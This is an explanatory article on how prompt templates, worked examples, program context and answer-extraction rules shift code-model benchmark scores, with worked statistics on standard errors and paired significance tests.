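# How prompt format changes the benchmark scores of code models

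## What a code benchmark prompt contains and how the answer is scored

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with software that marks the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare code models, which are large language models that write, translate or repair programs, and usually publish one percentage per model. Two of the best-known benchmarks date from 2021. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, and Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 short ones that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve.

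To test a model on a benchmark problem, someone has to put the problem into a prompt, the text that the model receives. They choose an instruction and a layout, and decide whether to include solved examples or code from the surrounding program. These choices can change the score even when the model and the problems stay the same. A published percentage therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. It also depends on the rest of the harness, the software around the model, which includes the prompt, any tools, the limits on time and length, and the scoring code.

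### One problem, three prompts

In problem 11 of MBPP, the task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its record in the benchmark file contains a one-sentence description, a reference solution and three tests. One test checks that `remove_Occ("hello","l")` returns `"heo"`.

The harness uses a prompt template to turn this record into a prompt. The template is the fixed text and layout into which the harness inserts each question. *Your First Task*, a guide to lm-evaluation-harness, describes configuration files in which a template can be a single line, with names in double braces standing for columns of the dataset. A benchmark's base prompt is the template that its authors choose as standard and use for the models they compare.

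A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the question but no worked examples. Here is one for problem 11, abridged and lightly reworded from EvalScope's *MBPP*, the documentation page of an evaluation toolkit:

```
You are an expert Python programmer.
Task: remove the first and last occurrence of a given
character from a string. Your code must pass:
assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("PHP","P") == "H"
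```

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question. EvalScope uses three by default; one is enough to show the principle.

```
Task: return the elements that two tuples share.
Your code must pass:
assert similar_elements((3,4,5,6),(5,7,4,10)) == (4,5)
BEGIN
def similar_elements(a, b):
    return tuple(set(a) & set(b))
DONE

Task: remove the first and last occurrence of a given
character from a string. Your code must pass:
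assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("PHP","P") == "H"
BEGIN
```

The solved example, whose task is unrelated to deleting characters, shows that code comes straight after the opening marker, that a closing marker follows, and that no explanation is wanted. Putting solved examples in the prompt became standard after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could do many language tasks from a few demonstrations in the prompt, with no further training. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021), which introduced MBPP, applied the method to code and set aside ten problems to serve as the examples.

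The last version adds program context, meaning material from the surrounding software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CoderUJB*, a benchmark built from real Java projects, supply the imports, the fields and the signatures of neighbouring functions. MBPP problems stand alone, so the file around `remove_Occ` below is an invention:

```
import string

VOWELS = "aeiou"

def find_first(s, ch): ...
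def find_last(s, ch): ...

def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    """Remove the first and last occurrence of ch from s."""
```

This prompt no longer includes the tests, though the harness still runs them. Instead, it gives the model two helper functions it might call and the signature, which is the line that sets the function's name and arguments. The end of the prompt looks much like a HumanEval problem, which the benchmark file stores as a signature and a docstring (the quoted description under the signature) for the model to complete.

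### Models that continue and models that answer

Whether a prompt should ask the model to continue a text depends on the model. A base model is pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code, so it continues the text it is given. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on pairs of instructions and responses, so that it answers requests. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual input for instruction-tuned models as a chat template, which wraps the request in special markers showing where the instruction ends and where the response should begin.

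A base model that receives the program-context prompt above may write a good function body and then continue with more code, because files usually contain more than one function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced HumanEval, cuts the output at the first sign of new material, such as a new line starting with `def`, `class` or `print`. A bare request in English suits a base model less well, since the most likely text after one programming exercise may be another exercise. Demonstrations help show the model what should come next, and *AutoCodeBench* (2025) includes three in the completion version of its problems for base models.

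Instruction-tuned models tend to surround their code with explanatory text. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the UK government's implementation of the benchmark, therefore puts an instruction before each problem that asks for the full function and only code. This instruction is a default setting that anyone running the evaluation can replace.

To compare the two types, Zeng and colleagues wrote each prompt twice, once as a chat request and once as a completion prompt with the context and instructions turned into code comments. They treat the two versions as equivalent because the content is the same. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the layouts differ, and that may be enough to change a score.

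### Getting the code out of the answer

Before running the tests, the harness tries to find the code in the model's response, a step called answer extraction. An instruction-tuned model might respond to problem 11 with a friendly opening line, then a correct function, then a paragraph on how the function works. If the harness passes the whole response to the Python interpreter, the opening line causes a syntax error and the correct solution scores zero.

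Extraction rules can be elaborate. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) looks first for the longest block that is labeled Python and parses as valid code, then for the longest valid block with any label, then for code with no closing mark or no marks at all. If it finds nothing, it treats the response as an empty completion. This is one kind of invalid answer, a response from which the scoring program cannot extract an answer. Harnesses normally count invalid answers as wrong.

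*CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extraction rule can matter. Eight open models translated programs from one programming language to another, and the study applied four extraction rules to the same outputs. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their tests for three of the models under three of the rules. "Fences" are the lines of backticks that mark off code in Markdown, a common text format.

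| Model | Remove fences only | Expect code in a correctly labelled block | Score each line for signs of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 0.00 | 17.91 |

Dolphin-Mixtral scores slightly higher than Codestral under the crudest rule, but Codestral scores twice as high under the most tolerant one. Llama 3 scores zero under the rule that expects a correctly labelled block, even though the prompt asked for that format and showed an example. The differences within each row come from the rules, not from what the models wrote. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports a smaller effect for Dream 7B, whose raw outputs scored around 8% below its published HumanEval result, largely because of fences left around the code. Extracting the code narrowed the gap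 to under 2%.

The tolerant rule is better for finding out whether a model can program. But as Chang and colleagues point out, cleaning up the output before scoring hides habits that matter in a code editor, where the suggestion goes straight into the file with any commentary left in.

### From test results to a percentage

The harness joins the extracted function to the benchmark's tests and runs them. A solution is correct if it passes every test. The tests run in a sandbox because nobody has checked what the generated code does. In OpenAI's *human-eval* repository, the line that executes the code is disabled by default so that users will read a warning before enabling it.

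A solution can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Austin and colleagues found that all of their best model's solutions to problem 11 deleted *every* occurrence of the character. These solutions passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. They would have failed on a string such as "hellolloll". From a sample of 50 problems, the researchers estimated that the solutions to about 12% of the problems they had counted as solved would fail tougher tests.

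Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a passing solution on one try and a failing one on the next. The standard measure for this situation is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all tests. Chen and colleagues generate n solutions per problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems.

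C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k solutions in which none passes, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share in which at least one passes.

Suppose the harness draws five solutions to problem 11 and two pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is unbiased, whereas using the pass rate to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 gives an estimate that is too low on average. If the benchmark also has a second problem with no passing solutions and a third where all five pass, pass@1 is the average of 0.4, 0 and 1, or about 47%, and pass@2 is the average of 0.7, 0 and 1, or about 57%.

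Generating more solutions per problem makes the estimate steadier. Chen and colleagues generated 200, Zeng and colleagues generated 20, and Inspect Evals generates five by default. However many solutions are generated, every average still has a standard error because the number of problems is limited. The standard error is the typical amount the average would vary with a different set of problems.

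In some benchmark tasks, the model classifies code instead of writing it. In defect detection, for example, it has to say whether a given function contains a bug. The scoring program extracts the chosen option from each response and computes accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. If a model judges 100 functions and gets 52 right and 42 wrong, with six responses that the program cannot read, its accuracy is 52%. Leaving out the unreadable six would raise it to 55%. If half the functions contain bugs, guessing earns 50%, so leaving them out would raise the model's margin over guessing from 2 percentage points to 5.

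### What "prompt format" lumps together

People call almost any edit to a prompt a change in "prompt format". To check whether an edit changes only the format, it helps to ask whether one version would tell a human programmer more about the job than the other.

Some edits to a prompt add information that the task needs. The tests in the zero-shot prompt for problem 11 show the function's name, the order of its arguments and the type of value it returns. Without them, a model might write a correct function called `trim_ends(ch, text)`, and every test would crash. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 43.2% of MBPP problems when the prompt gave only the function's name, and 55.2% when one test was added. A problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts succeeded. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024)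 uses a task that reads, in full, "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format." The function also takes an optional time zone, which only the signature shows. When the study's prompts left signatures out, models often misjudged the number or order of the arguments.

Other edits add demonstrations of how to answer. The `similar_elements` example shows what a finished answer looks like, but contains no information about removing characters. The term "few-shot" doesn't always refer to such demonstrations. Khojah and colleagues use it for input-output pairs for the function the model has to write, for instance that 4523 and 3600 should give 01:15:23+01:00. Such a pair gives information about the task, so it is more like a signature than a solved problem about tuples.

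Other edits change only wording or layout, such as writing "delete" for "remove" or replacing a colon with a line break. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) separates these from edits that change the task. One set of its altered prompts drops a constraint from the docstring, another rephrases it and renames identifiers, and a third adds typing errors and stray syntax. In problem 11, dropping "and last" changes which function is requested, but misspelling "occurrence" does not.

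A gain from added information is unsurprising and often welcome. The programmer would have done better with that information too, so the gain shows that the original question was incomplete and that the model can use what was missing. Rewording changes neither the job nor the programmer's answer, so any gain reflects how well the template happens to suit that model, and another model may do better with the old wording. Gains from demonstrations are harder to classify. They count as layout effects if the demonstrations only bring the output into a shape that the extraction rule can handle, but as information effects if the demonstrations reveal a convention that the tests enforce, such as returning a tuple instead of a list.

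Real prompts seldom separate demonstrations from other information. Replacing the solved example for `remove_Occ` with the invented file removes a demonstration and adds two helper functions, so a higher score could come from the new information, the loss of a distracting example, or both.

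## Program context against worked examples in Java tasks

Zeng and colleagues replaced worked examples with program context in prompts for real Java code. Their 2024 benchmark, CoderUJB, has 2,239 questions from 17 open-source projects. Newer models have superseded the ones they tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the comparison between the two prompt formats is unusually direct.

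### The questions and the context prompt

The projects come from Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs, each with its faulty and corrected code. Zeng and colleagues made five tasks from them.

| Task | Questions | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Function writing | 238 | A function body that fits a comment and a signature |
| Test writing from code | 140 | A test for an existing class |
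| Test writing from a bug report | 451 | A test that reproduces the reported bug |
| Program repair | 470 | A corrected version of a faulty function |
| Defect detection | 940 | A verdict on whether a function has a bug |

In the four tasks where the model writes code, it gets 20 attempts per question, and the harness runs each attempt inside the original project. A new or repaired function must pass every relevant test, and the function-writing questions average about 162 tests each. A test written from code counts as correct if it runs successfully and covers the code it is meant to check. This is a fairly low bar because a test that runs may still be badly chosen, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out.

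Functions from real projects are harder to write than standalone exercises. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval but only 30.52% on CoderUJB's function-writing task.

The context prompt for that task has six parts. Here is the published example, abridged and lightly reworded, with labels added:

```
// 1. Imports
import org.apache.commons.math3.linear.LUDecomposition;
class GLSMultipleLinearRegression
    extends AbstractMultipleLinearRegression {
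// 2. Fields
  private RealMatrix Omega;
  private RealMatrix OmegaInverse;
// 3. Signatures
  protected RealVector calculateBeta();
  protected RealMatrix calculateBetaVariance();

// 4. Task description
Write calculateBeta, using the class outline above
and the comment below.

// 5. Function comment
/** Generalized least squares estimate of beta:
    b = (X' Omega^-1 X)^-1 X' Omega^-1 y */

// 6. Function signature
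protected RealVector calculateBeta() {
```

A program extracts the first three parts from the Java file. The imports list outside classes the file can use. The fields are the variables that each object of the class holds, and the signatures show the class's other functions without their bodies. The last three parts define the task.

The outline helps with this formula by showing that the class already has a field for the inverse of Omega and what type that field has. It also shows that the project has a class for factoring matrices, which is useful for the other inversion. The outline has no field for X or y because the class gets them through its parent, whose code isn't in the prompt. The model therefore has to guess how to access them or rely on having seen the parent's code in training.

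For test writing, the prompt outlines the class under test and the class that will hold the test. For repair, it includes the faulty function.

### Context against one and four examples

Zeng and colleagues compared this prompt with what they call standard few-shot prompts, containing one or four worked examples. They took the examples from questions they had rejected while building CoderUJB, or from other benchmarks for the same task. They left out test writing from bug reports because earlier research suggested that program context does not suit it. In defect detection, the examples scored slightly higher than the context. The other three tasks gave these pass@1 scores, in percent, for two open base models:

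| Task | Model | Program context | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function writing | StarCoderBase-15B | 15.32 | 12.18 | 11.66 |
| Function writing | CodeLlama-13B | 21.91 | 12.84 | 14.50 |
| Test writing | StarCoderBase-15B | 12.14 | 3.93 | 5.57 |
| Test writing | CodeLlama-13B | 12.61 | 7.04 | 7.57 |
| Repair | StarCoderBase-15B | 6.56 | 4.14 | 4.64 |
| Repair | CodeLlama-13B | 4.50 | 4.07 | 4.10 |

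Models scored higher with program context than with worked examples in all six comparisons. With context, CodeLlama solved 90 of the 238 function-writing questions at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 55 with one example and 57 with four. In test writing, StarCoderBase scored more than twice as high with context as with four examples. The tests also covered more code with context. CodeLlama's attempts together covered 15.66% of the lines under test, compared with 8.65% with one example. Using four examples instead of one made little difference, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

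### Why real projects need the right names

A Java compiler rejects a function that refers to a field that doesn't exist or passes a value of the wrong type. A model's code can have the right logic and still score zero because it uses `omegaInv` where the project has `OmegaInverse`, and a worked example from another project can't supply the right name.

In CoderUJB, 94% of the functions CodeLlama-13B wrote with the context prompt were valid Java syntax, but only 63% compiled. For tests written from code, the figures were 71% and 38%. Wrong names and types are common reasons that valid syntax fails to compile, so the outline evidently leaves a lot for the model to guess. There are no matching figures for the few-shot prompts, so these rates don't show directly whether context reduces such errors.

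Tests pose an extra difficulty because they usually have to construct the objects they use. *YATE* (2025), which presents a test-generation tool, gives the example of a Java class called `Pay`. Its constructor involves two types that the project defines in other files, one of which is an interface, which Java code cannot instantiate directly. A model that sees only `Pay` is unlikely to work out how to create either object, so the tool searches the project for the relevant constructors and adds them to the prompt. *Context Matters* (2026) reports a similar lesson from another tool, learned after repeated failures in industrial use. Getting tests to compile depended critically on spelling out the project's dependencies instead of leaving the model to infer them. This may be why context made such a large relative difference to test writing in CoderUJB.

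### How far the evidence supports the conclusion

Zeng and colleagues conclude that program context is useful for function writing, test writing and repair. The evidence is good for the first two, but for repair it depends on the model. With program context instead of four worked examples, StarCoderBase scored 1.9 points higher on repair, but CodeLlama scored only 0.4 points higher. With 20 attempts at each of 470 bugs, 0.4 points is about 38 extra successful repairs out of 9,400 attempts. Two bugs going from never fixed to always fixed would have about the same effect. The study gives no standard error for this difference, but a single score of 4.5% on 470 bugs can have a standard error of up to about one point. Zeng and colleagues mention only StarCoderBase when they describe the repair gains, and "no clear difference" would be a fair summary for CodeLlama.

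A small gain in repair would make sense because the class outline has less to add. The prompt already contains the faulty function, and most of its names and types are presumably right, since real bugs tend to affect a small part of a function.

A bigger problem with treating this as a test of prompt format is that the context prompt contains facts about the project that the few-shot prompts lack, so most of the gain could come from those facts rather than the format. For function writing, test writing and repair, the experiment also didn't include a prompt with neither context nor examples, or one with both. It therefore can't show how much the context helped, whether the examples did any harm, or whether adding examples to the context would have helped.

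*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compares zero-shot and few-shot prompts for writing tests, but gives every prompt the same extracted imports, signatures, type annotations and known edge cases. This design is cleaner because differences in the results can't come from one prompt including more of the program.

### Testing the ingredients separately

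Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, filled in the missing combinations for a related question. They gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash functions to write for real projects and varied three ingredients:

- file context, meaning everything above the target function in its file
- similar code, meaning the five most similar snippets from the project
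- called functions, meaning the project functions that the correct solution uses

A prompt in *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025) shows the difference between the last two. The model has to complete the function `send_message`. The prompt includes the source of `send_reset_msg`, which is similar code, and a description of `send_player_input`, which the new function might call.

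Gu and colleagues tested all eight combinations on two benchmarks, RepoExec and CoderEval. These are the pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Added to the request | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | Gemini, RepoExec | Gemini, CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.62 | 18.26 | 16.90 | 17.39 |
| File context | 29.01 | 30.43 | 30.99 | 23.04 |
| Similar code | 16.90 | 20.00 | 17.18 | 13.48 |
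| Called functions | 25.63 | 25.65 | 26.20 | 22.61 |
| File context and similar code | 22.53 | 14.35 | 24.22 | 13.91 |
| File context and called functions | 37.75 | 36.52 | 38.59 | 25.22 |
| Similar code and called functions | 25.36 | 22.17 | 27.32 | 19.13 |
| All three | 29.86 | 19.57 | 32.67 | 22.17 |

File context raised the score in every case. Similar code had little effect by itself, and adding it to the file context lowered the score by 6 to 16 points. On CoderEval, both models did worse with file context and similar code together than with neither. Gu and colleagues suggest that many projects don't contain a function close enough to the target to be useful, so the snippets mislead the model.

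These results support the idea that context helps models on CoderUJB, and that the examples may have lowered their scores. But the snippets are not worked examples, since they come without a question for the code to answer. The called functions are also a strong hint, because the researchers took them from the correct solution. A tool in real use would have to guess which functions matter.

Part of the benefit of file context may come from the called functions that happen to be in it. Among the CoderEval tasks that GPT-4o mini could not solve without help, it solved 47% when the file context included every called function and 20% when it included none. The first group has only 17 tasks, though, and on RepoExec the gap was much smaller, 28% against 24.5%. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) presents a method for finding such functions without seeing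 the solution, by following the links between pieces of code. The method beat other retrieval methods on CoderEval by 12.1% to 42.8%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation*, used something much closer to a worked example. They asked five open models to write tests for 778 methods from the same 17 Java projects that CoderUJB uses. For each method, they added the most similar method in the project and its existing tests to the prompt. These examples contained names from the right project, but they didn't help and in some cases lowered the results. The researchers attribute this to the gap between the retrieved tests and the kind of test that models write well.

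Including the other methods of the class as context also made the tests worse overall, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the length of that material. Their harness added the project's classes to each test file as imports before compiling it. A missing import therefore did less harm than it might have elsewhere, which limited how much context could help.

### When more surrounding code stops helping

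If context helps by supplying names and types, it should help most when a function depends on other code in the project. We can check this with *YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 215 C and C++ functions from four large projects, grouped by the location of the most distant code each function calls. The paper compares a prompt with no project code against one with ideal context, the source and description of every project function that the original solution calls. The scores are pass@10, in percent.

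| Furthest call | Functions | CodeLlama-13B, no context | CodeLlama-13B, ideal context | DeepSeek-Coder-33B, no context | DeepSeek-Coder-33B, ideal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 16.28 | 13.95 | 24.44 | 20.93 |
| Standard library | 35 | 27.27 | 36.36 | 34.29 | 36.36 |
| Same file | 46 | 21.74 | 51.11 | 19.15 | 41.30 |
| Same package | 48 | 10.91 | 24.07 | 21.43 | 40.00 |
| Elsewhere in the project | 38 | 13.51 | 25.00 | 15.00 | 41.67 |

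The functions that call other project code gained 11 to 29 points. Those that call nothing did slightly worse, by one or two functions per model. Valeev and colleagues write that the context hurt performance there, but this is doubtful given such small drops. The benchmark also defines the ideal context for these functions as empty, so there was no surrounding code to distract the model.

Functions that call only the standard library should also have had little or no program context to add, yet CodeLlama gained 9 points on them, or about three functions. Changes of that size are probably noise. Among the functions that do need project code, the smallest gain was only about four functions, but all six comparisons showed gains and most were much larger.

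Repair experiments show in more detail which context helps. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave GPT-5-mini 500 real issues from Python projects and tried 61 combinations of files, functions and line numbers as context. The model made 15 to 17 times as many repairs when shown the faulty files as when shown no files. Adding related files usually helped further, and successful repairs were most common with roughly six to ten of them.

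Adding more lines around the bug often lowered the score. In those cases the extra lines gave the model no new code, because the prompt already contained the full text of any file it referred to. They only added line ranges to a secondary list, which the model was instructed to consider only if needed. Sepidband and colleagues conclude that line numbers mainly show the model where to make the change, and that precise line numbers work best.

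#### Hardware code and a limited prompt length

*MHRC-Bench* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of code completion, in languages that engineers use to design computer chips. The model fills a gap of one to five lines, and the score is the share of answers that match the original code apart from comments and spacing. This is stricter than running tests, because a correct answer with a different variable name counts as wrong.

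The researchers varied the length of the prompt from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The table has results for GPT-5 and for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained further on hardware code. HLS (high-level synthesis) is a way of describing circuits in C or C++.

| Prompt length in tokens | Qwen, Verilog | GPT-5, Verilog | Qwen, HLS | GPT-5, HLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.48 | 29.13 | 30.70 | 32.02 |
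| 1,024 | 34.45 | 30.13 | 33.55 | 33.55 |
| 2,048 | 41.93 | 34.40 | 38.16 | 31.40 |
| 4,096 | 36.42 | 32.87 | 32.68 | 32.24 |
| 8,192 | 37.60 | 34.71 | 33.77 | 36.73 |

All four models that Zou and colleagues trained further did best at a prompt length of 2,048 tokens. The researchers think that longer prompts overwhelm small models with noise, but the results also fit another explanation. The researchers had cut every training input to 2,048 tokens, so the models saw nothing longer in that training.

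GPT-5 shows no such peak. When the researchers allowed it up to 400,000 tokens of related project files, its HLS score rose to 44.30%, and its Verilog and Chisel scores also improved. Its score on VHDL, its weakest language, stayed at about 15%.

The choice of code mattered more than the amount. With the prompt fixed at 2,048 tokens, a retrieval method called RLCoder raised GPT-5's Verilog score from 34.4% to 36.2%, while another, GraphCoder, cut it to 15.7%. GraphCoder was built for Java and Python, and even after Zou and colleagues adapted it, it retrieved few of the definitions that hardware code relies on. In high-level synthesis (HLS), only 1.8% of its snippets contained a function definition, compared with 16.9% for a third method, RepoCoder. The irrelevant snippets took up space that useful code could have filled. *Rivet* (2026), which concerns coding agents, uses the term "context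 utility dilution" for selected code that looks relevant but lacks the facts the task needs.

Zou and colleagues also compared their default prompt, which has no worked examples, with one that puts three completion examples before the target. Both prompts were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the examples left less room for the code around the gap. All eight models scored lower with the examples. GPT-5 lost only 0.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.2, and differences this small mean little because the study gives no confidence intervals. The five models with extra training lost between 1.5 and 3.8 points, but their training had not included prompts with worked examples, which put that format at a disadvantage.

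The researchers had to replace an earlier run of this comparison because they had forgotten to change the example when they switched languages. As a result, some models were completing code in one hardware language after seeing an example in another.

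## Reading a three-point difference in defect detection

Defect detection is the one CoderUJB task in which the context prompt did not clearly beat worked examples. Zeng and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Program context | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 48.60 | 49.68 | 51.51 |
| StarCoderBase-15B | 50.32 | 51.19 | 48.70 |

They describe the context prompt as slightly less accurate than the few-shot prompts. This is true in three of the four comparisons, but StarCoderBase scored 1.6 points higher with context than with four examples. The largest gap is for CodeLlama, which scored 2.9 points higher with four examples than with context. Half the functions in the set contain a bug, so guessing would score 50% on average, and all six scores are within two points of that. CodeLlama's gap may therefore be due to chance rather than to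 an effect of the prompt, such as imports and signatures distracting the model from the function it has to judge.

The paper gives a total of 940 questions, made from the faulty and corrected versions of 470 bugs. An accuracy of 48.60% isn't possible with that total, because it would require 456.8 correct answers, and 457 would give 48.62%. If the total is 926, every defect-detection accuracy in the paper, for these two models and 19 others, corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. That is 463 pairs, so seven bugs apparently dropped out before scoring. On this count, CodeLlama got 450 questions right with context, 460 with one example and 477 with four, so the 2.9-point gap is 27 questions.

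### How far chance can move a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Researchers usually want to know how well a model finds bugs in Java code in general, and these 463 bugs are a sample. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score.

The standard error measures how different. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, its score on that question is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging N independent questions divides the variance by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

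SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With p near 0.5 and N = 926, this comes to 0.0164, or about 1.6 percentage points. In questions, it is about 15.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone because both can vary by chance. If the scores are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.64² + 1.64²), about 2.3 points or 21.5 questions. CodeLlama's gap of 27 questions is therefore 1.25 standard errors. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time.

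Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if equally good prompts would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval extends the same distance on each side of the observed difference. If someone repeated the study many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from −1.6 to 7.5 points, so four examples could be much better than context for CodeLlama or slightly worse.

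The number of questions matters as much as the size of the gap. In Miller's example, one of two fictional models leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Only the MATH difference is statistically significant, even though it is smaller.

### Comparing the answers question by question

The calculation so far treats the two prompts' scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens this to comparing one student's result on this year's exam with another's on last year's. If the second student scored higher, last year's exam may have been easier. When both students take the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same gap is stronger evidence that one student is better.

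CodeLlama judged the same functions under every prompt, so a paired comparison is possible. Questions that it got right under both prompts, or wrong under both, don't help to separate the prompts. Only the disagreements do, meaning the questions where one prompt led to a correct answer and the other did not. If the prompts are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either of them, like a coin toss. In D tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √D. This gives McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar:

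z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions answered correctly only with the four-example prompt, and c is the number answered correctly only with the context prompt. The difference b − c must be 27, the gap in the totals, but the sum b + c could be almost anything. The table shows how much this sum affects the probability of a gap at least this large if the prompts are equally good (last column).

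| Disagreements | Only four examples right | Only context right | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 64 | 37 | 2.69 | 0.7% |
| 151 | 89 | 62 | 2.20 | 2.8% |
| 189 | 108 | 81 | 1.96 | 5.0% |
| 301 | 164 | 137 | 1.56 | 12% |
| 463 | 245 | 218 | 1.25 | 21% |

The gap is significant only if the two prompts produce different verdicts on fewer than about 190 questions, or roughly one in five. The bottom row shows the expected result if CodeLlama guessed at random each time, since two random verdicts differ half the time. In that case, z is the same with or without pairing.

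Published accuracies don't include the number of disagreements, so we can't tell from them whether the gap is significant. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that on most benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For CodeLlama, this would mean a standard error of 1.6 points, about 230 disagreements and a z of 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance. But the rule comes from comparing different models on benchmarks where some questions are much harder than others, so it may not hold for one model scoring near chance with two prompts.

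Readers don't need to rely on the rule here, because Zeng and colleagues released all their generated results and a short script could count the disagreements. Miller recommends that papers report the paired standard error themselves. This is the standard deviation of the score differences on each question, divided by √N. The formula also works when scores are fractions, and when answers are simply right or wrong, it gives almost the same result as McNemar's test.

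### Two versions of every bug

All these formulas assume that each question is drawn independently from the pool. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they include several questions about the same thing, and the simple standard error is then usually too small. Miller found that accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics questions in several languages.

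In CoderUJB's defect detection, grouping may have the opposite effect. Each bug contributes two functions, the faulty one and its corrected version, which often differ by only a line or so. A model that misses the difference will give both the same verdict and get exactly one right, so it will score 50% on any set of pairs, with no sampling error. CodeShell-Chat-7B, another model in the study, scored 50.00% with no invalid answers. Giving the same verdict all 926 times would produce that score, but a mixture of verdicts could too.

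Real models presumably fall somewhere between a fixed verdict and independent guesses. If a model gives the same verdict on both versions of 90% of the bugs, the standard error of its score is about 0.7 points instead of 1.6. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in the study, 52.16%, which Zeng and colleagues call marginally better than guessing. By the simple formula, that is 1.3 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance could easily explain. If GPT-4 gave matching verdicts on 90% of the bugs, its score would be 2.9 standard errors above 50%, which would be fairly good evidence of a small ability to find bugs.

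The pairs also affect McNemar's test. If changing the prompt moves CodeLlama from "bug" to "no bug" on both versions of a function, it now gets the faulty version wrong and the corrected version right. The test counts two disagreements, but they always cancel, so they can't contribute to a difference in the totals. If 200 of 301 disagreements came from 100 bugs of this kind, and the other 101 all belonged to different bugs, the correct value of z would be 2.7, not 1.6.

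A researcher can handle this by adding up the changes within each bug, then computing the standard error from the 463 net changes. Miller gives a formula that does this for groups of any size. However, the bugs come from only 17 projects, and bugs from the same project may resemble each other, which would push the standard error back up.

### Asking each question more than once

CodeLlama gave one answer to each defect-detection question, compared with 20 in the code-writing tasks. Wang uses the term prediction noise for the variation between repeated answers to the same question, and data noise for the variation from the choice of questions.

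Asking each question several times reduces only prediction noise. Averaging 20 answers per question would cut the standard error of the difference between prompts from 2.3 points to 0.5 if CodeLlama's verdicts were coin flips, but would change nothing if it always gave the same verdict on the same function. Miller works through a case in between, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. In that case, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

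Pairing and averaging work especially well together, because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise. Wang estimates that when two models have an accuracy of around 50% on HumanEval, an unpaired difference between them has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

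The benefit of pairing can be larger when the systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing raised z to 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. One model run with two different prompts also gives two closely related systems, so a prompt experiment could benefit as much.

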